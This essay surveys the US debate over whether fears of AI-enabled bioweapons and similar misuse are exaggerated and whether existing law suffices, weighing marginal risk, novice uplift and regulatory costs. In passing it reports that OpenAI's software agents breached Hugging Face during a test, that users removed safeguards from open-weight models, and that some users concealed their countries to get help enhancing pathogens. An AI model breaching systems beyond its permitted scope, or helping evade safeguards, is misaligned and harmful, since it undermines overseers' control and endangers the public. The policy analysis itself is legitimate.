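# The argument that fears of AI catastrophe are exaggerated and that existing law already covers bioweapons and similar misuse

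## The dispute and the terms it uses

One side of the dispute over how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) argues that fears of catastrophe are exaggerated and that existing law already deals with the worst misuse. The dispute is mostly about weapons, and most of it takes place in the United States. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Since 2023 some scientists, executives and legislators have warned that this could help people without special training kill on a very large scale. Critics of new regulation reply that the models help very little, and that anyone who used them this way would already be committing a grave crime. The two sides disagree about whether companies that build the most capable models, or sell the materials an attacker would need, should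 have legal duties before anyone has been harmed.

### How the dispute began

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. His company had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could help someone misuse biology. He said in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that some steps in such work require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in a textbook, and that models could already supply part of it, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this trend, he saw a substantial risk that in two to three years, without precautions, models would fill in all the missing pieces, which could "greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" for a large-scale biological attack. He asked Congress to protect chips and models from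 theft, fund research on testing, and require new models to pass safety tests before release, much as cars and aeroplanes must. Reuters reported in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) that senators of both parties voiced alarm.

The warning was a forecast, and the public got only a coarse summary of the study behind it. In a more theatrical warning that year, Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, walked into a White House office building with a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) retells his account that a chatbot had given him the recipe. The demonstration made a strong impression on officials, but it is little evidence of what a beginner could do, because Casagrande was already an expert.

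Replies followed in early 2024. Dean Ball, a policy writer, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk* that proponents of regulation had shown the public hardly any evidence. ITIF, a Washington think tank, drew a lesson about premature regulation in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*. The dispute then moved to California, where a bill called SB 1047 would have required developers to test the largest models for catastrophic dangers, as Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

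### Two claims, four positions

Sceptics usually make both an empirical claim, that AI adds little to the danger of catastrophic misuse, and a legal claim, that existing law already covers that misuse. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) combines the two in the notes to *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a January 2026 podcast. The firm says that existing criminal law should apply to people who break it with the help of AI, and that any new law should start from a clear account of what danger AI adds.

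Neither claim follows from the other. A chatbot could be useless to a poisoner in a country with no law against poisoning, and very useful to one in a country with strict laws. A person can therefore accept both claims, only the first, only the second, or neither, and these four positions lead to different policies.

| | Existing law covers the misuse | Existing law leaves gaps |
|---|---|---|
| **AI adds little danger** | Pass nothing new; enforce the statutes in force | Close the gaps where they lie, for example at laboratories and DNA suppliers, whether or not attackers use AI |
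| **AI adds much danger** | Spend more on detection and prosecution, and use existing powers sooner | Put new duties on model developers, on suppliers, or on both |

Two writers at a16z argue against passing new AI laws. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), Martin Casado argues from experience that people once called the language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but far stronger models have since been in use for years with little effect on the threats people face. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Matt Perault argues that existing law already applies. A murderer is liable whatever tool he used, and lawmakers do not write separate rules for making hammers. Perault finds "no exceptions in the law for AI", though he accepts that prosecutors may need money and training. This approach is called use-based regulation. It punishes harmful uses of AI and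 puts no duties on building or releasing models. The alternative is a preventive rule, a legal duty that applies before any harm occurs, such as testing, registration or screening.

Perault's examples are fraud, civil-rights violations and intimate images shared without consent. He does not discuss biological weapons. His principle works for fraud, where a court can order repayment, but applying it to an epidemic requires further argument. His firm also invests in the start-ups that would have to comply with new duties. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, makes the legal claim more cautiously on another of the firm's podcasts, *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet*, saying that existing laws may already address many of the risks.

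Ball doubts that a language model alone gives an attacker much beyond what the internet offers, but he rejects the claim that existing law is enough. He wants the law to require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and automated laboratories to check who their customers are. He argues that a government can control laboratory equipment without policing software because the equipment is specialised and physical. *AI and Biorisk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly argues that even non-experts can cause biological harm without AI, and that existing policies on risky research are too vague to apply well.

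The empirical claim also depends on when it is made. An article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review describes AI's *current* effect on biological threats as minimal but still calls for mandatory monitoring and adversarial testing in AI development. These positions are consistent if models are improving, and Amodei himself acknowledged in 2023 that the models available then were unreliable helpers.

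I know of nobody who defends the reverse combination (much added danger, sufficient law) across the board.

 全

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early, detailed case for preventive rules, including registration and possibly licences for developers. But they grant in a footnote that various laws should already cover anyone who deliberately builds a narrow model for a dangerous purpose. Their case for new rules concerns general-purpose models, whose dangerous abilities can appear without anyone seeking them.

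Other analysts reject both claims. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center say AI tools can reduce the expertise, time and money needed to make a biological weapon, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls current US measures "ill-equipped" for the threat.

Part of the legal disagreement is about the word "covers". A law can cover an attack by making it a crime or by requiring someone to prevent it. Hardly anyone doubts that releasing a deadly pathogen is a crime. Two people can therefore agree on the content of every statute and still disagree about whether the law is sufficient.

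### What counts as misuse

Amodei singled out biology but suspected that "similar misuse" was possible by cyber, chemical and nuclear means, and he wanted tests for radiological dangers too. A biological weapon uses a pathogen, such as a virus or bacterium, or a toxin from a living thing. A chemical weapon uses a manufactured poison such as a nerve agent. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Cyberattacks belong on the list when they are destructive enough, for instance when they disable power or water supplies. An argument about one of these dangers does not necessarily apply to the others. A contagious pathogen, unlike a nerve agent, can spread far beyond the place of release, and arguments about laboratory skill have no bearing on cyberattacks, which need no laboratory.

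Attacks short of catastrophe also matter in this dispute. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, the version of the RAND commentary published in TIME, calls for more attention to chemical and explosive attacks, which it describes as more probable. It adds that someone who tries to use AI for such an attack today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow".

In every case so far, a person wants the harm and uses the model as a tool. A separate worry is harm that no person intended, which could come from an accident or from an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) that pursues a permitted goal by dangerous means. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an agent has started a biological-weapons project by itself. The difference matters in law because serious crimes usually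 have a mental element, the intent or knowledge that a prosecutor must prove. If nobody meant the harm, there may be no criminal to punish, and the claim that criminal law is enough becomes much weaker.

### Models, safeguards and added danger

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable models that *could* threaten public safety, but the first definition is better here because the dispute is about whether such models are dangerous. Biological design tools, by contrast, are specialised AI programs that predict the structure of proteins or design new ones, and they take some expertise to use.

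Both kinds are dual-use, meaning they can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Developers respond with safeguards, which make a model refuse dangerous requests or block those requests. Safeguards are most reliable when the model runs on the developer's own computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the weights), so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer cannot recall the copies or see by default how people use them, and that users can remove the safeguards through further training.

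The same paper gave the debate its standard measure, marginal risk, which is the danger a technology adds to what people could already do without it, for example with a web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes the method. An assessor specifies the threat, works out the existing risk and defences, produces evidence of what the model adds, asks how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found in early 2024 that research on biological and other misuse was insufficient to determine the marginal risk.

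Proponents of new rules accept this kind of comparison. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) includes an early Anthropic threshold that also measured risk against a baseline without language models. But Casado uses "marginal risk" more strictly, to mean a new *class* of risk that requires a fundamental change of policy. Suppose a thousand people could carry out a certain attack unaided, and a model raised that number to ten thousand. The marginal risk would be large under Kapoor and colleagues' definition, but it might be zero under Casado's because the attack is of a familiar kind, unless so many possible attackers overwhelmed the usual ways of stopping them.

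In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. The virologist Marc Eloit comments on these cases in Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2*. Sceptics can quote his remark that he saw nothing in them that people could not have achieved without AI, while proponents can quote his point that AI puts the methods within reach of more people.

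Novice uplift is how much better untrained people do a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. Researchers have tried harder to measure it than any other part of marginal risk. It matters because few people have both the skill and the motive to carry out a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks remain very rare. Amodei fears that a model would give the skill to people who have only the motive.

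### The stages of a biological attack

An attacker has to acquire a pathogen or toxin, or the materials to make one, then produce enough of it, prepare it in a form that can do harm, and release it. The two sides disagree about which stage is hard. Amodei stressed missing knowledge, which a model might supply. Ball stresses equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing. He notes that ChatGPT can give him the recipe for an elaborate hare dish without making him able to cook it. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies pandemic risks, told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side less well, since most tests of AI models concern laboratory work. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks article whose author works on AI and bioengineering, argues that AI already helps moderately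 skilled people alter existing viruses but will not let anyone make them without vital supplies.

An attack fails if any stage fails, so help with only one stage has a limited effect. If a novice has a one-in-ten chance at each of the four stages, and the stages are independent, he would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. A model that guaranteed success at one stage would raise this to once in 1,000, which is ten times as likely but still improbable. Whether that counts as a small danger depends on how many people try and how many would die.

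### Who stands where in late 2026

Both camps include people from industry. In September, Amodei called for a ban on using AI to produce biological weapons and on companies letting customers do so, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr, which cited a *New York Times* analysis. SlashGear's *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* reports that executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have urged Congress to require screening of DNA orders. By contrast, a16z still opposes rules on building models. Among specialists, Al Mauroni continues to argue the sceptical case in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that chatbots have so far had a fairly limited effect on biological risk, but that models built for biology could change this.

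In Congress, the pressure for a law now comes largely from concern about unintended harm rather than misuse. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported in September that senators of both parties were negotiating a safety bill amid concern that developers were losing control of their models. Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety and a pending frontier-AI bill that its Democratic sponsor may advance without her Republican co-author.

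## The case that the danger is exaggerated and the law sufficient

Sceptics have rarely made their case as a single argument. Their essays, policy papers and testimony to Congress together rely on five empirical premises and three legal ones.

1. The fair comparison is between an AI model and the internet or a textbook, and by that comparison models add little. Casado argues this for AI in general, and Ball argued it for biology in early 2024.
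2. Knowledge is not what holds attackers back. They lack equipment, materials and laboratory skill, as Ball also argued.
3. Biological weapons have little appeal because they are hard to use. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, takes this view.
4. Experts took back their early alarms once they had studied the matter. ITIF made this argument in April 2024.
5. The people who raise the alarm may gain from regulation. Casado warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms turn its rules to their own advantage.
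6. Law is technology-neutral, so a crime committed with AI is still a crime. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, says so, as do Thierer (2025), of the R Street Institute think tank, and his sometime co-author Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute.
7. Duties on building models weigh most on small firms and on developers of open-weight models. Perault and Thierer both press the point about small firms, and Ball the one about open models.
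8. Legislators should wait for a demonstrated gap before they add to the law. This is the position of a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*.

Proponents conclude that governments should use existing law to prosecute people who misuse AI, and should put no new duties on those who build or release models.

The list combines premises from arguments about different issues. Lewis was writing about treaties with China and Russia, and NetChoice about hiring, lending and copyright. Some of the premises are also hard to reconcile with each other.

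### Models and search engines

Ball argued in 2024 that language models learn from text on the internet, so nobody should expect one to discover new science. He added that people without expertise, equipment and the means to run experiments could not make a new weapon even with a model's help, and that people who had all of these probably would not need the model.

A good tutor helps a student without teaching anything new to science, by picking out what matters, explaining it at the right level and noticing mistakes, which a library cannot do. The first step of the argument overlooks this kind of help when it infers that models give no new help because they give no new knowledge. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that GPT-4o did better than 53 percent of expert virologists on a test of their field, and that the later o3 reached the 95th percentile.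 Both models came out after Ball wrote. Doing well on a test is much easier than making a weapon, and trials with real beginners are better evidence, but scores like these are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model is just a faster index to the web.

The dilemma also leaves out moderately skilled people, such as a laboratory technician or an engineer from a neighbouring field. According to War on the Rocks, AI already helps these people, since its tools outperform experts at certain design tasks. No one knows how many of them would want to do harm, but a model could give those who do the help they need to succeed.

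Casado's stricter sense of marginal risk sets a higher standard than Ball's. His examples of a new class of risk come from computer security. They include internet worms and the discovery that a country that relies more on computers than its rivals is also more exposed to attack through them. He finds that the discussion of AI's marginal risk still rests on "research questions and hypotheticals". That may well have been true in December 2024, but it supports only the weaker claim that nobody knew how large the added danger was, not the claim that it was small.

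Casado cites the record to argue that the risk is small, not just unknown. Besides GPT-2, he points to the fear that faked videos would skew the 2024 US presidential election, of which he says he has not seen a single meaningful example. The absence of harm so far is good evidence about harms that would occur often if they occurred at all, such as election fakes, but poor evidence about rare disasters. If AI raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the chance of five years in a row without one would fall only from 99.5 to 95 percent, so five such years would be little evidence that AI had not raised the risk.

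The appeal to the record reflects a broader outlook, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor state most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, but say the word is not meant to understate its impact. They reject pictures of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. Someone who accepts this outlook can still think that AI needs safety rules, as electricity does.

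Even a correct estimate of a small probability would not finish the empirical half. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula for risk:

R = H × E × V

Here H is the probability of the hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. Benthall complains that people who warn of extinction never say precisely what the hazard is, since "AI" names too many things. The complaint is fair, though it has less force against a warning about pathogens. But the sceptics' arguments about knowledge, equipment and appeal are all about H, and leave out E and V. If AI added one chance in 10,000 per year of an attack that killed ten million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, and a sceptic would have to call that toll small, not just the probability.

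A sceptic can reply that such figures are made up, as the ones in the last paragraph are. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, warns about the assumptions behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk". This is a reason to distrust both high and low estimates.

### Hard to make or hard to use

Ball and Lewis both think a biological attack is difficult, but for different reasons. Ball thinks the weapons are hard to make. Lewis writes that biological weapons are "easy to create, but hard to use". He says they are unpredictable and just as likely to infect the attacker. He grants that AI makes it easier to design more sophisticated weapons, but denies that it changes the reasons not to use them or makes them less difficult to use.

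A sceptic can't argue both that production is easy and that it is hard. He could claim only that some stage of the process is hard, which might be enough, but he would then have to say which stage and show that AI doesn't help with it. If Lewis is right that production is easy, much of the world's protection depends on people who could attack choosing not to. Governments are probably very reluctant to attack, because they have populations of their own to lose. Someone who expects to die in the attack, or who wants to kill indiscriminately, has less reason to hold back.

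Some biologists doubt the danger for a different reason. War on the Rocks names Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who have experience with both AI and synthetic virus design, among those it considers too dismissive. It argues against the view that virus design is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best humans can do, and that production would take more top experts than even a state could gather. Both men have relevant skills and no evident stake in the regulation of chatbots, so their doubts deserve more weight than an investor's. Those doubts apply more to new super-viruses than to modest changes to known ones.

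The companies accept part of this argument. In a passage quoted by Futurism, OpenAI says that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials "remains a barrier", but that such barriers "are not absolute". The two sides therefore disagree about how much these barriers hinder misuse and how quickly they are weakening.

If sceptics are right that the obstacle for attackers is materials and equipment rather than knowledge, then the law has to guard materials and equipment. Ball drew that inference himself, which is why he wants new rules for DNA suppliers and automated laboratories. Lewis is more doubtful about physical controls, and recalls that officials once considered restrictions on breweries, whose vats can also produce biological weapons. Both may be right, since fermenters are common and DNA synthesis machines are not. But Ball's premise supports the conclusion that existing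 law is enough only if someone shows that the physical controls now in force already work.

### Alarms withdrawn and renewed

ITIF argues that experts warned of a danger in 2023 and withdrew the warning within a year. It cites a warning that chatbots would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy", and a claim by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, that experts broadly agreed on the risk. It contrasts these with three findings from early 2024. RAND concluded that the "current generation" of language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement in accuracy on tasks related to biological threats. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up, judged that language models did not significantly increase the risk. ITIF says that banning open-source models in 2023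 would have been a severe overreaction.

ITIF looks right on that last point. Nobody has shown that the open models of 2023 helped anyone towards a weapon, and a ban would have hurt researchers considerably. But the RAND sentence covers only the models available at the time, and ITIF's summary drops that restriction, turning a result about early models into a claim about language models in general.

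OpenAI has since changed its assessment. In April 2025 it concluded that its models were approaching the level it calls high risk, at which a model could substantially increase the likelihood and frequency of bioterrorist attacks. Futurism reports a later warning that forthcoming models might help "highly skilled actors" create bioweapons. The fears of 2023 were mostly about beginners, so this warning does not confirm them. But OpenAI is one of the three sources ITIF cites to show that experts have changed their minds, and it no longer holds the view ITIF quoted. ITIF's argument needs to account for that later change too.

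### Who gains from the alarm

Critics attribute the AI industry's warnings to several kinds of self-interest. Some allege regulatory capture, saying that large AI companies ask for rules because they can afford to comply and their smaller rivals can't. Others see the warnings as advertising. Futurism's report, for example, describes OpenAI as "bragging" that its models might be able to build bioweapons. Benthall notes that the alarm of September 2026 came just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, though he adds that many founders of AI companies held these worries long before. Breakthrough Journal mentions another theory, that the industry's leaders want a slowdown because they can't sustain the spending.

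These theories are in tension. A company hoping to impress investors with its product's power would not obviously want them to think the product might have to be withdrawn. The Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warns of an "existential threat to humanity". Lawyers list every conceivable risk in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions, so the warning doesn't prove that the company is sincere, but it also does little to sell the shares.

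People who argue that the danger is exaggerated can have a financial interest too. Casado and Perault write for a16z, which invests in AI companies. The firm responds in its roadmap that its funds run for 10 to 20 years, so it loses if the industry sells unsafe products for a quick profit. This argument has some merit for ordinary defects but less for catastrophes, which would overwhelmingly harm people who are not investors.

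The public can use a speaker's motives to judge how far to believe a claim it cannot check. The companies' motives mattered in 2023 because readers had to take most of the study behind Amodei's testimony on trust. Once researchers publish their methods and results, those motives have little bearing on whether the results are true.

Ball has a different worry about capture, which does not assume that anyone is insincere. In 2025 he argued on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that every group whose jobs AI threatens, including teachers' unions, actors and therapists, would press a central AI regulator to protect its members, and that an office created to prevent pandemics would end up deciding who may teach. He pointed to laws in Nevada and Illinois that stop chatbots from providing mental-health services, which he considers interest-group politics. His argument is about how to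 design a regulator, so it would hold even if the danger from AI were large. It would matter more in that case, because distracting the regulator would do more harm.

### The same crime with a new tool

A law is technology-neutral when it forbids an act or a result without mentioning the instrument. A NetChoice page gives examples by pairing kinds of misconduct with the law that applies to them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles bias in hiring, the Federal Trade Commission and its state counterparts handle deceptive marketing, copyright law covers stolen text, and civil suits and state statutes address faked intimate images. NetChoice claims only that existing law "often" covers such misuse.

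Thierer gave a House subcommittee a similar list in May 2025, adding product recalls, product-defect law and the common law. Democratic officials had already taken a similar position. The heads of four federal enforcement agencies under President Biden had declared that their powers extended to automated systems, and the attorney general of Massachusetts had said in 2024 that state laws applied to AI "just as they would in any other context". In *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) argues that America already has a broad legal system for curbing dangerous conduct and only needs to apply it to AI, with narrow rules to fill any gaps.

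This is largely correct about the reach of the law, and it refutes the argument that AI needs regulation because it operates in a legal vacuum. However, none of these texts mentions biological weapons. An attack with them would still be a crime, since the criminal law on weapons is severe and a prosecutor would not need a new statute to charge a poisoner who had consulted a chatbot. But the texts do not address whether remedies designed for consumers and employees would work on mass murder.

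Raus argues that if an AI system, for example, "commits fraud" or "hacks a network", the answer is to enforce existing laws. His example of OpenAI's software agents breaching Hugging Face during a test raises another difficulty. Technology-neutral law copes best when a criminal uses a new tool, but a court cannot put an AI system on trial, and the mental element of the crime may be missing if no person meant the break-in to happen.

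### What rules on development would cost

Perault cites the internet's history to argue that the law should regulate the use of AI rather than its development. Congress put no duties on TCP/IP, which moves data between computers, or on the protocols for websites and email. People were free to build with these protocols and were legally responsible for what they did with them. He says duties on model developers would break with that practice and favour large companies, which can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance. Thierer told Congress in 2025 that state legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in under five months, and asked it to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing hundreds of definitions and liabilities.

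The parallel with protocols is imperfect. A protocol passes messages regardless of their content, while a frontier model can explain to a user why his experiment failed. If the developer can see that the experiment is dangerous, it can refuse to help, which the designers of TCP/IP never had the opportunity to do.

A legislature can write a rule that largely spares small firms. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, the 2025 successor to SB 1047, only large frontier developers must publish a full safety framework, while those making less than $500 million face a lighter transparency report. The bill also excludes risks from information that a model gives in substantially the same form as a public source. That exemption applies the marginal-risk argument, which suggests that sceptics have had some influence on the laws even though they failed to stop them.

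Open-weight models are a harder case, because a size threshold does not help when the developer can't control copies. Ball objected in 2024 that software is a form of knowledge and spreads like knowledge. He compared rules on the *use* of models in medicine or government procurement to a school board's choice of textbooks, and a minimum standard for all models to a ban on publishing unapproved books. He argued that to enforce such a standard against people planning an attack, the government would have to remove scientific data, open models and training software from the internet, which would take something like China's Great Firewall. He also had a motive he rarely stressed at the time. He later told 80,000 Hours that widely available models would keep a few companies from becoming as dominant as South Korea's family conglomerates. He was also willing to consider that open models are "actually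 terrible".

Scientists also have a complaint, though more about safeguards than statutes. Wain-Hobson cites an academic who fears that a company like Anthropic could decide by itself that a line of research is too dangerous and shut it down. Wain-Hobson has little patience with this, since the researchers in question had hidden who they were. Still, the problem is real, and honest users face it under voluntary safeguards as well as compulsory ones.

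### From illegal to prevented

NetChoice argues, "Existing law can protect Americans." That is plausible in its own examples. A bank that discriminates has an address, a licence and money, so a regulator can find it after the first complaints and make it compensate the victims, and other banks take notice. In such cases, making something illegal comes fairly close to preventing it, or at least to repairing the harm.

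A person who releases a contagious pathogen may be dead, unidentified or penniless, and their first offence may be the catastrophe. Making the attack a crime therefore protects people only if the threat of punishment or the work of the police stops enough attackers in time, an assumption the sceptical texts rarely state. Ball, whom many count as a sceptic, mocked this omission in the 80,000 Hours interview: "the terrorist is liable for the pandemic, and I look forward to suing them". He added that AI companies still have a responsibility to reduce such widely discussed harms.

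Sceptics can point out that attempts, conspiracies and the possession of certain materials are also crimes, so police can arrest a plotter who has hurt nobody. Existing law also includes preventive rules, such as registration for dangerous pathogens and licences for exports. These are good replies, but they leave open whether anyone would notice the preparations for an attack. If AI lets one person do quietly what used to take a team with suppliers and colleagues, fewer people are in a position to notice.

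Another reply is that rules on developers do not prevent attacks either, because attackers won't obey them. Ball remarked in 2024 that someone planning a chemical attack is presumably unconcerned about the Commerce Department's standards for AI. But these rules apply to developers, who usually comply, and they deny attackers help whether or not the attackers obey the law. Ball's stronger argument was that attackers can later get the same help from other models. In late 2023 the French company Mistral released an open model that matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 of 2022 at about a quarter of the size. If that pattern holds, a rule that covers only frontier companies delays an attacker by a year or two. Whether the delay justifies the burden of the rule depends on how governments use the time, for instance whether they improve the screening of DNA orders or the supply of vaccines.

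### Waiting for a gap

The technology-neutrality of existing law matters less to the argument than its prominence suggests, because making an attack illegal does not necessarily prevent it. A few gaps in the law will do little harm if AI adds almost no danger, and the fact that an attack is a crime offers little reassurance if AI adds a lot. The case against new duties on developers therefore rests on the estimate of the danger, the burden of regulation, and the principle that legislators should act only on a demonstrated gap. The history of past alarms and the motives of those raising the current one affect how much one trusts the other side, but the conclusion could stand without them.

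The principle of waiting is partly a judgement about which mistake is worse. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ball argued that regulation is hard to undo, and that a government acting on a guess about a fast-changing technology may lock itself into the wrong path. Being 60 or 70 percent confident in a forecast might justify an investment, he said, but not a policy that binds millions of people. He allowed exceptions where the threat is well defined, as with quantum computing. Governments have good mathematical reason to expect that future machines will break today's encryption, and he thought they were right to begin replacing it. He said biosecurity and cybersecurity are areas of AI that resemble this case, so his argument for waiting is weakest for bioweapons and similar misuse.

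A failed fraud prosecution can reveal a gap in the law, and the harm is tolerable, but with a pandemic weapon nobody wants to learn from the first failure. Homeland Security News Wire similarly argues that the lack of a documented case involving AI agents should not end the inquiry. In its roadmap, a16z sensibly proposes that a federal technical office could test what models can do in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and that the Justice Department should look for gaps in the law. Evidence could then come from testing instead of a disaster. But the office would need access to the models. Unless Congress requires developers to grant it, which would impose a duty on them before any harm has occurred, the evidence will come only from those who volunteer. The disclosures a16z would accept as legal requirements would not provide this evidence, because they cover a model's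 maker, release date, languages, intended uses and licence terms, but not tests for dangerous abilities.

The roadmap contains a larger concession on cyberattacks. Casado wrote in 2024 that AI "appears to be tremendously safe". His firm now says that AI allows people with minimal technical skills to carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, which amounts to novice uplift. The firm argues that this creates no new net risk because AI also strengthens defenders. That might be true of software, where a defender can find and repair a flaw with the same tool that an attacker would use to exploit it. But attackers and defenders would have to gain about equally, and the firm offers no measurement. Equal gains are less likely in biology, because a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people.

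### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Ball has revised his views more openly than anyone else in this camp. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024, though less strongly after its final amendments, because he was less confident than others about the nature of the catastrophic risks. About a month after those amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and he concluded that AI abilities would grow much faster than he had assumed. In 2025 he supported SB 53. He no longer treats dangerous misuse as speculative, though he still thinks most proposed regulation is premature and dislikes rules that apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

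In his September 2025 testimony, Thierer also left more room for new rules than the slogan about existing law suggests. He asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models, partly because state officials lack technical expertise and access to classified intelligence. He wanted two federal bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to oversee the safety of these models instead, with more money and authority if necessary. He was open to new transparency requirements and tailored liability rules. He objects mainly to state and European-style regulation, and much less to government oversight of the most capable models.

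The alarm of September 2026 prompted new sceptical statements, including Lind's *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026). Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who disclaim any expertise in computer science, are more measured. They see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face breach acted of their own volition, and they expect new risks to look much like old ones. They also write that software need not be autonomous "to do terrible damage" in the hands of governments or criminals, and that both developers and governments must deal with this. Their remedies are closer at hand and less sweeping than either camp supposes.

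## The case that AI models lower barriers and that existing law comes too late

Very few people have both the wish to kill on a large scale and the skill to do it, and AI could give the skill to people who so far have only the wish. Amodei bases his case about biological weapons on this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He credits the idea to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned 25 years earlier that new technologies would put mass destruction within reach of individuals. Proponents of new rules add that rare but enormous disasters make up most of the expected loss, that existing law threatens the attacker but not the company that supplied the skill, and that nobody can take back an open-weight model after its release.

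### Skill and intent

Amodei suspects that skill and murderous intent rarely occur in the same person. A person who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined character and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting, but he probably can't make a dangerous virus. Exceptions are rare, though they include Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombing campaign lasted nearly 20 years before the FBI caught him.

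Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's view. He replies in a footnote that if an attack takes great ability, those who succeed at it will be capable, whatever the other would-be attackers are like. That is sound, but it also means that the record of successful attacks can't confirm his view. His better evidence is that less capable people do commit the crimes that require little ability.

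He worries more about a model that patiently guides someone through the process than about one that supplies a recipe. He compares this to technical support talking a customer through a repair, except that it would go on for weeks or months. He thought only that the models of early 2026, without safeguards, were approaching the point where they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process. When he writes of making everyone the equal of a trained virologist, he means later, much stronger models.

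### The arithmetic

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that 1 million people have the skill, that 1 person in 10 million has the intent, and that the two are independent. The expected number of capable attackers is then

1,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.1

If AI raises the number of people with the skill to 100 million, the expected number of people with both the skill and the motive rises to 10, even though the motive is no more common than before. The chance that there is at least one such person rises from about 10 percent to more than 99.99 percent. Amodei can therefore accept that the motive is extremely rare and still worry, because "it only has to materialize once".

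Other assumptions, equally invented, give very different results.

| Assumption | Capable attackers before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and intent are independent | 0.1 | 10 |
| People who already had the skill are ten times *less* likely than others to have the intent (1 in 100 million) | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| People who already had the skill are much *more* likely to have the intent (1 in 1 million, against 1 in 1 billion for others) | 1 | 1.1 |
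| Independent, but AI gives the skill to only 2 million more people | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Independent, but other obstacles stop 99 of every 100 capable attackers | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The second row reflects Amodei's view. It makes AI look worse than assuming independence does, because the newly skilled people are the more dangerous group. A sceptic might prefer the third row, arguing that anyone determined enough to kill thousands would already have learned how. In that case AI adds hardly any risk. I don't know of any data showing which row is closer to the truth.

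In the table, a person also either has the skill or lacks it. Amodei instead estimated a change in probability, saying that as of mid-2025 models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. If ten untrained people tried, each with a one-in-1,000 chance, tripling that chance would raise the expected number of successes from 0.01 to 0.03, which is a real increase but far smaller than a hundredfold one.

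Obstacles that hinder everyone equally, as in the last row, reduce the danger but not the proportion by which AI increases it. Obstacles that mainly hinder novices, such as a supplier's policy of shipping only to established laboratories, reduce both.

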